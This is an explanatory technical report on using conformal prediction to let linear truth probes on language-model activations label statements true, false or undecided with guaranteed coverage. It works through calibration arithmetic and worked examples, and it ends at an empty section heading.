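# Conformal prediction for truth probes: labelling statements true, false or undecided from a language model's activations

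## Probes for truth and the problem with their raw scores

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to sort statements into true and false. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a classifier's output into a set of labels, with a limit chosen in advance on how often the set omits the correct label. Combining the two gives a probe that can also leave a statement undecided. The reasons for combining them are how a probe computes its score and how little that score means by itself.

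Researchers examine a model's internal state because its written output can mislead. A model sometimes produces a falsehood because it lacks the relevant information, but it can also do so when its internal state seems to distinguish that statement from true ones. Researchers use probes to try to detect falsehoods of the second kind.

### Tokens, layers and activations

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia." as an example. A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The last token here is the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds the update to that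 token's vector.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). The model predicts the next token from only the last layer's activation at the last token. A probe reads the other activations, which are intermediate results.

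So even a short statement yields hundreds of activations, and someone has to choose one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They gave a model a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and a second prompt that replaced Chicago with Toronto. They saved the activations from the true version, then reran the false version while swapping in one saved activation at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps over the statement's final word and closing punctuation moved the answer. This suggests that information about the whole statement collects there, which is why many later probes read the final token.

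Studies differ on which layer is best to probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the task. Early layers already separate true from false in simple statements about cities, but only later layers do so for arithmetic.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, worked out in a toy model, of why a language model would separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements in the training text, telling true from false helps to predict the next word.

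### From an activation to a score

To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled statements ("The city of Riga is in Latvia", true; "The city of Riga is in Estonia", false; and a few thousand more), runs each one through the model and saves the activation at the chosen token and layer. The researcher then fits a direction, which is a vector of the same length as the activation, and a single number called the bias. The probe's score for a statement is

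score = activation · direction + bias

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. A positive score counts as true and a negative one as false.

An invented example with three numbers in place of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Let the direction be (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the bias −0.6. If the Latvia statement has the activation (2, −1, 0.5), its score is 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the probe labels it true. If the Estonia statement has (−1, −1, 0.5), its score is −0.8, and the label is false. Geometrically, the activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and the score is a signed distance from it: the sign gives the side, the size gives how far away the activation lies. (The unit of distance depends on the length of the direction vector, which is 1 in this example. This will matter shortly.)

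There are several ways to find the direction. The standard one is logistic regression, which picks the direction and bias that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−y · score))

over the training statements, with y = 1 for true and y = −1 for false. This quantity is large when the score has the wrong sign and shrinks towards zero as the score grows in the right direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, add a penalty on long direction vectors, and use the result for the related job of predicting whether a model's own answers are correct.

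### Two earlier probes

Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, the mean-difference probe. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. A refined version also corrects for how the activations spread around their averages. On the larger LLaMA-2 models, the probe was about as accurate as logistic regression, and its direction had more effect on the model's behaviour. With both probes trained only on statements about cities, they added each direction to the activations of false statements in a 13-billion-parameter model. The mean-difference direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gives for true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic direction. The probe is a decent classifier, but in the comparison in *How Context Shapes Truth*, the most accurate were logistic regression and a linear support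 vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin.

Negation caused trouble for these early probes. A probe that has trained only on sentences such as "Riga is in Latvia" can fail on "Riga is not in Latvia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. One, call it g, points from false to true in all statements. The other, q, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. With m for the average activation of the topic, their approximation gives four cases:

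| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | m + g + q | m − g − q |
| Negated | m + g − q | m − g + q |

A mean-difference probe built from the top row has the direction 2(g + q). In the bottom row, true and false negated statements differ by 2(g − q). The dot product of these two vectors shows that the gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to |g|² − |q|². If g is the longer vector, the probe still scores true negated statements higher than false ones. If the lengths are equal, it doesn't separate them, and if q is longer, it scores the false ones higher.

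All three situations seem to occur in one model. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction accounts for in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%, and probes from the early layers labelled negated statements almost perfectly in reverse. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing, and how a probe handles "not" depends on its layer.

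The truth-and-polarity probe of Bürger and colleagues applies this idea. It learns g and a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences, reduces each activation to its two coordinates along these directions, and fits a logistic regression to those coordinates. On topics absent from training, it reached 93.9% accuracy, similar to ordinary logistic regression (94.6%) and slightly above the mean-difference probe (92.2%). It outperformed both on 104 role-play replies in which the model had clearly lied or clearly told the truth, with 93.8% accuracy against 90.5% for the mean-difference probe and 79% for logistic regression.

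### Why the score is not a probability

These accuracies are averages over a test set, but someone who uses a probe on a single statement wants to know how far to trust that one answer. The probe's score might seem to indicate this, with a score of 5 deserving more trust than a score of 0.1.

Perhaps it does, but we can't tell how much more. A signed distance can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not a probability. The usual fix is to apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The Latvia statement's score of 1.0 becomes 0.73.

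Multiplying the direction and the bias in the example by three leaves the boundary and every label unchanged, but the Latvia score becomes 3.0 and the sigmoid returns 0.95. The sigmoid changes the range of the scores but adds no information about how often they are right.

A probe's score of 0.95 can be read as a probability if the probe is calibrated, meaning that 95% of the statements it scores at 0.95 are true and the same match holds at every other score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) warn in *Distribution-free binary classification* that classifiers are not calibrated by default, and that without strong assumptions about the data there is no reason to expect their scores to approximate probabilities.

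The mean-difference probe's raw scores would be calibrated only by luck, because the length of its direction is the distance between two averages, and nothing ties that distance to an error rate. Logistic regression's scores are more likely to be calibrated, because training sets their scale. But if some boundary classifies every training statement correctly, scaling up its direction and bias always lowers the training loss, so the fit never settles and the outputs pile up near 0 and 1. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for separable data with fewer examples than dimensions. Truth probes can easily be in that position. The city dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has 3,999 training statements, and an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers.

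Penalizing the direction's length stops it from growing without limit and generally improves calibration. The scale of the scores then depends on the penalty strength the researcher picked, and the strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. More data does not fully solve the problem either. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression without a penalty is over-confident even when the data follow a logistic model and examples far outnumber dimensions, with an error roughly proportional to dimensions divided by examples. The proof assumes that inputs are normally distributed, which may not hold for activations, but their experiments suggest that the effect extends to other inputs.

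A further difficulty, specific to truth probes, is that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different biases, as Bürger and colleagues found. If a probe uses one bias for both, the same score can mean different things for "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Estonia".

Scores near 0.5 are the hardest to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that such a score may mean that the model is unsure about the statement, or that the probe is poor at separating true from false in that part of the activation space. For example, a probe at an early layer might score all arithmetic statements near 0.5 because the model hasn't worked out the sums yet, even if it can do so ten layers later.

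One can try to correct the raw scores by fitting a second model on held-out labelled statements to map them to probabilities. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) do this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, but caution that the corrected scores may not match the language model's own degree of belief. This correction is sensible and often helps, but Gupta and colleagues proved that no fitted sigmoid of this type (the classic version is Platt scaling) can guarantee calibration for every possible data distribution. Methods that sort scores into a limited number of bins can provide such a guarantee, as can methods that output a set of labels instead of a probability.

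### A forced answer

A probe with two labels, even a perfectly calibrated one, has to label every statement true or false, depending on whether its score is above or below zero. It therefore gives one of these labels to "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", although neither place exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated the names from the letter patterns of real ones and checked them against a geographical database and a web search, so no model is likely to have learned anything about them.

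Nothing in the calculation makes such statements score close to the boundary, where a cautious user could discard them. In the three-number example, the direction has a zero in second place, so the second number of an activation has no effect on the score. If a statement about an invented city had the activation (2, 50, 0.5), it would be far from anything in the training data and would still score 1.0, the same as the statement that Riga is in Latvia. A real probe reduces 4,096 numbers to one, and most of the ways an activation can be unusual don't affect the score.

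Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a mean-difference probe on Llama-3-8B. It separated true from false statements about cities well, but it gave most statements about invented cities scores typical of true or false ones. The probe still labelled these statements true or false after a conformal step allowed it to abstain.

A user needs to be able to set an error rate in advance, such as one miss in ten, and have it hold whatever the scale of the scores. The probe also needs the option of leaving a statement undecided.

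## How conformal prediction turns scores into label sets with guaranteed coverage

In conformal prediction, the user first picks an error level α, say 0.1. For each new statement, the method then returns a prediction set containing every label that is plausible at that level. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label. It is at least 1 − α, here 90%, provided that the new statement comes from the same source as a batch of statements with known labels. The method uses only the order of the probe's scores, so it doesn't need to convert them into probabilities.

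### Trying out both labels

The idea goes back to *Learning by Transduction* by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), who wanted to measure confidence in each individual prediction of a support vector machine. They tested it on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s. They took 800 labelled digits, added one new digit, and trained the machine twice, labelling the new digit 2 the first time and 7 the second.

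The boundary of such a machine depends on only a few of its training points, called support vectors, which are mostly close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Suppose that the new digit becomes a support vector when it is labelled 7, and that only 40 of the 801 digits are support vectors. If 7 were the right label, the new digit would be as likely as any of the other 800 to be a support vector, so its chance of being one of the 40 would be about 5%. The label 7 is therefore doubtful, and the machine can predict 2 with 95% confidence.

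Gammerman and colleagues proved that at most 5% of predictions are both wrong and made with at least 95% confidence, with a corresponding limit for every other confidence level. Confidence in their experiments was typically 90–95%. Their method was slightly less accurate than an ordinary support vector machine. On 100 test digits, it made five errors and left one digit undecided, while the support vector machine made one error. They therefore suggested keeping the support vector machine's predictions and attaching the new confidence measure to them.

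Retraining a classifier for every candidate label of every new case takes a lot of computation. Split conformal prediction, the version that suits truth probes, takes less. The researcher trains the classifier once and sets aside some labelled examples for calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit this version to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues from 2002.

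### The procedure

1. Fix the probe, including its direction, bias, layer and token.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, which is a number that says how badly a candidate label fits a statement. For a linear truth probe, a simple choice is minus the probe's score for the label "true" and the probe's score itself for the label "false".
3. Take a calibration set of n labelled statements that played no part in training. Compute the nonconformity score of each one with its correct label.
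4. For a new statement, compute the nonconformity score of each candidate label in turn.
5. Turn each of these into a conformal p-value: ψ = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1).
6. Put the label in the prediction set if ψ > α.

The p-value is the share of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at least as bad as the candidate label's. A p-value of 0.02 means that, with this label, the new statement would be among the worst-fitting 2%, which rarely happens when the label is correct.

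There is no need to count through the calibration set for every new statement, because the rule amounts to a single threshold. Let m be the number of calibration scores strictly below the candidate's score. Then ψ = 1 − m/(n + 1), and ψ exceeds α exactly when m is less than (n + 1)(1 − α). Since m is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up to

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and require m to be less than k. Fewer than k calibration scores lie below the candidate's score exactly when the candidate's score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. So the prediction set holds every label whose nonconformity score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score, and the whole calibration set boils down to one number.

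With very few calibration statements, k is larger than n and no such threshold exists, so every set contains every label. Avoiding this requires at least 9 calibration statements at an error level of 0.1, and at least 99 at 0.01.

### An example with 19 calibration statements

Suppose the calibration set has 19 statements, with these (invented) nonconformity scores in increasing order:

−2.6, −2.3, −2.1, −1.9, −1.8, −1.6, −1.5, −1.4, −1.2, −1.1, −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.7

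A negative score means the probe put the statement on the correct side of its boundary, so this probe got 17 right and 2 wrong. With α = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.2.

The statement that Riga is in Latvia had a probe score of 1.0. The label "true" has a nonconformity score of −1.0. Nine calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is (1 + 9)/20 = 0.5 and it is included in the set. The label "false" has a nonconformity score of 1.0. No calibration score is that large, so its p-value is 1/20 = 0.05 and it is excluded. The table also includes the Estonia statement, which has a probe score of −0.8, and a third statement very close to the boundary.

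| Probe score | p-value of "true" | p-value of "false" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Latvia) | 0.50 | 0.05 | {true} |
| −0.8 (Estonia) | 0.05 | 0.45 | {false} |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | {true, false} |

The third set holds both labels, so the probe leaves that statement undecided.

With 19 calibration statements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, so a user who asked for an error level of 0.04 would always get both labels, however good the probe.

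The scale of the scores no longer matters. Tripling the probe's direction and bias triples the 19 calibration scores along with the new ones, so every count and every prediction set stays the same. Using one minus a label's sigmoid output as its nonconformity score doesn't change the sets either, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores.

### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration statements and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so is a shuffled list. If someone shuffles a file of 20 city statements, calibrates on the first 19 and treats the last as new, each of the 20 was equally likely to be the new one.

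A prediction set covers a statement if it contains the correct label, so only the correct label's nonconformity score matters for coverage. The wrong label's score affects only the size of the set. The same fixed formula produces this new score for the correct label and the 19 calibration scores, so the 20 scores are exchangeable too. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the threshold exactly when at least 18 calibration scores lie below it, so it must be the largest or second largest of the 20. The chance of that is 2/20, so the coverage is exactly 90%.

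For any n, with k no larger than n, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, we get

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 100 calibration statements and α = 0.1, for example, the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

Ties can only raise the coverage, because a calibration score equal to the new one raises the label's p-value. The lower bound therefore always holds, but the upper bound can fail. If a probe gave every statement a score of zero, all the scores would tie, every p-value would be 1, every set would contain both labels, and the coverage would be 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this by adding the probability of a tie to the upper bound.

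The n + 1 in the formula for k also follows from the rank argument. With 10 calibration scores and a coverage target of 90%, the formula gives k = 10, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. The new score is one of 11 and exceeds this threshold only if it is the largest, which gives a miss rate of 1/11, or 9%. The 9th smallest calibration score would be too low a threshold, even though 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it, because the new score exceeds it whenever it is among the top two of the 11, which happens 18% of the time.

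### What happens with a bad probe

The proof does not depend on the probe's accuracy or on how activations are distributed, so statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free. It also holds for every n, unlike many statistical results, which are only approximately right for large samples.

It can seem too good to be true that a useless probe yields valid sets. Suppose the probe's scores are pure noise, spread symmetrically around zero and unrelated to whether a statement is true. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold will be close to the value q that 10% of the scores exceed. Statements that score above q get the set {true}, those below −q get {false}, and the other 80% get both labels. Half of the single labels are wrong. Those wrong labels are 10% of all statements, exactly what the error level allows. (So α limits the misses among all statements, and the error rate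 among definite answers can be much higher.)

The coverage guarantee also holds for a probe that is reliably wrong, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues were on negated statements. Flipping the sign of all 19 calibration scores in the example gives such a probe and raises the threshold from 0.2 to 2.3. Every statement with a probe score between −2.3 and 2.3 now gets both labels, including the ones about Latvia and Estonia.

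Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the coverage guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, but the choice of score largely determines whether the sets are useful. A set containing both labels always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help the user decide between them. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe works, and one also has to look at the size of the sets.

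### How coverage varies with the calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new statement. In practice, someone calibrates once and applies the same threshold to thousands of statements. The realised coverage, which is the share of those statements whose label sets contain the correct label, depends on which statements were in the calibration set. If the calibration statements were unusually easy for the probe, the threshold is too low and the realised coverage stays below 90% for as long as that threshold is in use.

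We can work out how large this effect is if the statements are independent draws and there are no ties. Replace each nonconformity score with the share of all possible statements that have a lower one. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the realised coverage is simply the k-th smallest of n such numbers. It therefore follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vladimir Vovk. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the rank argument, and its standard deviation is about

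√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

At α = 0.1, this spread in coverage is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration statements and 3 points with 100. With 1,398 statements, roughly a third as many as in the city training set of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, it is 0.8 points. Halving the spread takes about four times as many statements. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples as a rule of thumb, which typically puts the realised coverage between 88% and 92%.

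A small calibration set can leave coverage well below the target. With 19 statements, the realised coverage is below 80% if at least 18 of the calibration scores come from the lowest 80% of all scores. This happens with probability 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹, or about 8%. So roughly one user in twelve who calibrated this way would have a probe that misses more than twice as often as intended, and they could not tell from the calibration set. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while its lower tail determines how often coverage falls this low.

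A user who wants coverage to reach 90% for most calibration draws, not just on average, can use a higher threshold. With 100 calibration statements, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score, and coverage then falls below 90% in about 45% of calibration draws. With the 95th smallest score, it falls below 90% in about 6% of draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to make this adjustment for any sample size and any tolerated chance of falling below the target. The adjustment makes the label sets somewhat larger, and it requires independent draws, whereas the guarantee on average coverage requires only exchangeability.

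Coverage measured on a test set varies more than the underlying coverage, because the test set is also a finite sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution alone. With 100 calibration statements and 200 test statements, its standard deviation is 3.6 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 86% would be no reason to suspect a mistake in the code. To check the code, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the calibration and test examples, splitting them at random many times, and checking that the average coverage is close to 1 − α. This takes little compute, because the nonconformity scores need computing only once.

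### Coverage within each label

The guarantee applies to true and false statements taken together. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this marginal coverage, meaning that it holds on average over new inputs and calibration sets. Coverage can still be poor for one label. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which two groups make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always cover the first group and never the second, overall coverage is 90%.

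Something milder can easily happen to a truth probe. Suppose that the probe's bias is a little too high. This raises every probe score by the same amount, which lowers the nonconformity scores of true statements and raises those of false ones. When both labels share one threshold, most of the misses will be false statements. With 800 true statements and 200 false ones, the results might look like this:

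| | Statements | Correct label missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 800 | 20 | 97.5% |
| False | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

Overall coverage exactly matches the target, but for two in five false statements the prediction set doesn't contain the label "false". This matters because people often use truth probes to catch falsehoods.

The remedy is to calibrate each label separately, which goes by the name of class-conditional calibration. To test the label "false", compare its nonconformity score with the calibration scores of false statements only:

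ψ(false) = (1 + number of false calibration statements with a score at least as large) / (1 + number of false calibration statements)

The label "true" gets its own p-value from the true statements in the same way. Choosing the comparison group doesn't require knowing the new statement's label, because the procedure tries every label and compares the statement with the calibration statements that have that label. If the statement is false, its score is exchangeable with those of the false calibration statements, so the rank argument applies within that group and coverage among false statements is at least 1 − α. The same holds for true statements, so overall coverage is also at least 1 − α.

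If the calibration set had the same make-up as the table, the threshold for "true" would be the 721st smallest of 800 scores, and the threshold for "false" would be the 181st smallest of 200. The first is lower than the shared threshold and the second is higher, so fewer sets include "true" and more include "false".

Calibrating each label separately leaves fewer statements for setting each threshold. The realised coverage of false statements depends on 200 calibration scores, so its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single threshold based on all 1,000. Each label also needs at least nine calibration statements at α = 0.1. With only eight false statements, every prediction set would include "false".

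Mondrian conformal prediction, the general form of the method, lets the user group examples by label, by a visible property of the input, or by both. For truth probes, an obvious property to use is whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The two kinds need slightly different biases, so a shared threshold could favour one over the other. Using four groups (true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated) would guarantee coverage for each. The user has to define the groups without looking at the calibration scores.

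### Coverage for a single statement

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee for each individual statement. Users would like such a guarantee, for example a 90% chance that the set for one particular sentence contains the right label, but dividing the statements into ever smaller groups will not produce a useful one.

The theorem concerns inputs that vary continuously, so the same input practically never occurs twice. If a method guarantees 90% coverage for every possible input, whatever the distribution of the data, then for every input it must include each label at least 90% of the time, whether or not that label is correct. With two labels, it must therefore return both at least 80% of the time, even if a perfect probe is available. A method that ignored the data and returned all the labels with probability 0.9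 and none with probability 0.1 would do equally well.

The proof compares our data distribution with a second one. Take an activation that clearly belongs to a true statement. The second distribution is identical to ours except that once in a billion draws, this exact activation appears with the label "false". The activation practically never occurs outside those draws, so "false" is its correct label under the second distribution. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for each activation under every distribution must therefore include "false" for this activation at least 90% of the time there. But a few thousand labelled statements from the second distribution would almost certainly look just like statements from ours, so the method must include "false" almost as often under ours. Making the rare draws even rarer removes the remaining difference.

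Because text is discrete, an activation can recur, and the guarantee is possible for inputs that recur often enough. One would calibrate each input separately, like the groups above. But at α = 0.1 this would take at least nine calibration examples of the same sentence, and their labels would already show whether it is true.

A compromise is to ask for 90% coverage in every group of statements above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. Running the ordinary method at a stricter error level achieves this. If each group makes up at least a tenth of all statements, an error level of 0.01 is enough, because even if every miss fell into one group, the method would miss at most a tenth of that group. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the method has to predict a number instead of a label, it is hard to do much better than this crude solution.

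A stronger guarantee is possible if the user specifies beforehand which properties matter. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, address the related problem of selecting, from a language model's sampled answers, a set that contains at least one correct answer. In simulated data with prompts of varying difficulty, they found that a single threshold gave too little coverage on hard prompts and more than necessary on easy ones. When they used a threshold that depends on measured features of the prompt, coverage stayed near 90% across ten levels of difficulty. The guarantee applies only to the features the user has chosen. A truth probe could use a similar threshold based on, for instance, sentence length, but its coverage could still be poor for some type of statement that the chosen features don't capture.

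### What to fix before calibration

The coverage proof requires the same scoring formula for the calibration statements and the new statement. That formula includes the probe's direction and bias, the layer, the rule for choosing a token, any rescaling of the activations, and the definition of the nonconformity score. The researcher can set these in any way that doesn't depend on the calibration statements.

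The worst mistake is to calibrate on the statements that trained the probe. When activations have more dimensions than the training set has statements, as with Llama-3.1-8B and the city dataset, a linear probe can almost always classify every training statement correctly, even if the labels are random. A probe trained on random labels has learned nothing, but every nonconformity score on its training data is negative. A threshold set from those scores is also negative, so a prediction set can never hold more than one label. On new statements with random labels, that label is right half the time, so coverage is at most 50%, not 90%. The coverage proof fails because the probe was fitted to all the other statements but not to the new one, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank.

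Choosing the layer on the calibration set causes a subtler problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar exercise, in which someone has two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data. Each model alone has valid coverage, but the chosen one may not, because its low error may be partly luck.

The more candidates a researcher chooses from, the more the choice can reflect luck. If a researcher calibrates 32 equally good layers, whose scores are unrelated to one another, on 100 statements, each layer's realised coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher who then picks the layer with the lowest threshold, because it gives the smallest sets, also picks the one with the lowest realised coverage, about 83% on average. Real layers of one model are strongly related, so the loss should be smaller, but the guarantee no longer holds.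 Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report each probe's results at its best-performing layer, which is compatible with the guarantee only if they chose the layer without using the calibration statements.

The rule for choosing which token's score to use has to be the same for calibration statements and new ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested several probes both with the last token's score and with the highest score of any token in the sentence. The highest score is usually larger than the last token's, so a threshold calibrated under one rule is wrong for the other.

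The error level α also belongs on the list. Trying several values and keeping the one whose sets look best on the calibration statements makes the rule depend on those statements.

Avoiding these problems requires only more labelled statements, divided into four separate batches: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer and token rule, one to calibrate, and one to test the result.

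## How a label set becomes true, false or undecided

A probe with two labels can return four prediction sets. The singletons {true} and {false} are definite answers. The set {true, false} means both labels are plausible at the chosen error level, and the empty set means neither is.

The empty set always misses the correct label, but a user learns as little from it as from the set containing both labels, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad have the probe abstain in both cases. This report likewise uses "undecided" for both. *Set-valued classification* (2021) points out that a set-valued classifier has a separate output for each case, whereas a classifier that can only answer or abstain has one output for both.

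For a linear truth probe with the usual nonconformity score, empty sets and sets with both labels both occur close to the probe's boundary. Which one occurs depends on the probe's accuracy and the error level, so it is a mistake to attribute them to different kinds of input. Merging them would lose information if they had different causes, as *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) proposes. *Classification with Reject Option* calls an empty set a novelty rejection, for an input unlike the training data, and a set with both labels an ambiguity rejection, for an input that fits both classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise describe an empty set as a sign that a statement is too unusual for any class.

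### Where the undecided statements lie

The nonconformity score of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad for a two-label probe is

exp(−y · s)

where s is the probe's score for the statement, and y is 1 for the candidate label "true" and −1 for "false". The product y · s is positive when the statement lies on the label's side of the boundary. For the statement that Riga is in Latvia, with s = 1.0, the label "true" has a nonconformity score of exp(−1) = 0.37 and "false" has exp(1) = 2.72. The exponential preserves order, so this score gives the same prediction sets as the simpler −y · s in the example with 19 calibration statements.

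A label enters the set if its nonconformity score is at most the conformal threshold q. Taking logarithms turns this into y · s ≥ t, with t = −log q. So "true" enters when s ≥ t, and "false" enters when s ≤ −t. The sign of t determines the rest:

| | {true} | {false} | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| t positive | s ≥ t | s ≤ −t | empty set when \|s\| < t |
| t negative | s > \|t\| | s < −\|t\| | both labels when \|s\| ≤ \|t\| |

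Either way, the undecided statements form a single band around the boundary. (If t is exactly zero, the band shrinks to the boundary itself.)

If the probe gets e of the n calibration statements wrong, t is positive exactly when (e + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. For a large calibration set, this means the probe's error rate is below α.

In the example, the probe got 2 of 19 statements wrong, and (2 + 1)/20 is 0.15. Since α = 0.1 is below 0.15, t is negative. The threshold on −y · s was 0.2, so t = −0.2, and every statement within 0.2 of the boundary gets both labels. At α = 0.2, the threshold is the 16th smallest calibration score, −0.3, so t = 0.3 and every statement closer than 0.3 gets the empty set. The statement that scored 0.05 has a p-value of 0.15 for each label, so it gets both labels at α = 0.1 and none at α = 0.2, although it is equally unusual in both cases.

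At a fixed error level α, the probe's accuracy determines whether some statements get both labels or some get neither. Suppose that the scores of true statements follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, that those of false statements do the same around −1, and that the calibration set is large. The probe then gets 16% of statements wrong. At α = 0.1, the threshold t is −0.28, and about 14% of statements get both labels. If the means are instead 2 and −2, the error rate falls to 2.3%, t rises to 0.72, and about 10% of statements get the empty set. The empty sets appear because the better probe gets fewer than the permitted 10% of statements wrong, so the threshold rises until 10% of the sets omit the correct label.

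Calibrating each label separately gives a value of t for each label, so the band is no longer centred on the boundary, but it still can't contain both kinds of undecided output. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove the equivalent result for classifiers that put thresholds on label probabilities. If "true" needs a probability of at least a and "false" at least b, an input can get both labels only if a + b ≤ 1 and neither only if a + b > 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The documentation of MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, accordingly attributes empty sets to uncertainty at the border between two labels, and says they disappear when the user asks for higher coverage.

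### The reject option

Classifiers that abstain near the boundary are much older than conformal prediction. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system that could reject a character, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In a simple version that Sadinle and colleagues use for comparison, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, ρ for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. If the more probable label has probability p, answering with it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Expected loss is therefore lowest if the classifier answers when p ≥ 1 − ρ and rejects otherwise, which is known as Chow's rule.

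Suppose that the sigmoid of a truth probe's score s were the probability of "true". With ρ = 0.2, Chow's rule assigns a label only when that label has a probability of at least 0.8, which means |s| ≥ log 4, or about 1.39. Chow's rule therefore also leaves a band around the boundary undecided, but the width depends on ρ, and the rule needs accurate probabilities. If someone triples the probe's direction and bias, the Chow band still ends at 1.39 and far fewer statements fall inside it, while the conformal band triples along with the scores. Chow's rule minimises the expected loss when the probabilities are right, whereas a conformal error level does not take losses into account.

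Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, replaced the penalty with a coverage requirement. Each class gets a region that must contain a specified share of its members, and inputs that fall in both regions need further investigation. The method aims to minimise this overlap. Lei also requires the two regions together to cover the whole input space, which rules out empty sets. If the classes are so well separated that the regions would leave a gap, Lei's solution assigns the gap to an arbitrary class. Sadinle and colleagues object that this hides the fact that the classifier could have met a stricter error level.

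For two classes, they propose filling the empty sets with the answers of an ordinary classifier. In a truth probe, this means giving each statement with an empty set the label for its side of the boundary. Coverage cannot fall, because adding a label never removes the correct one. For the more accurate of the two invented probes, coverage rises from 90% to 97.7%, and no statement remains undecided.

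The guarantee therefore doesn't require these statements to be left undecided, though there can be good reasons to do so. The filled-in labels would be right only about 80% of the time, and including them would raise the error rate among the probe's definite answers from about 0.4% to 2.3%.

### Strange statements with ordinary or extreme scores

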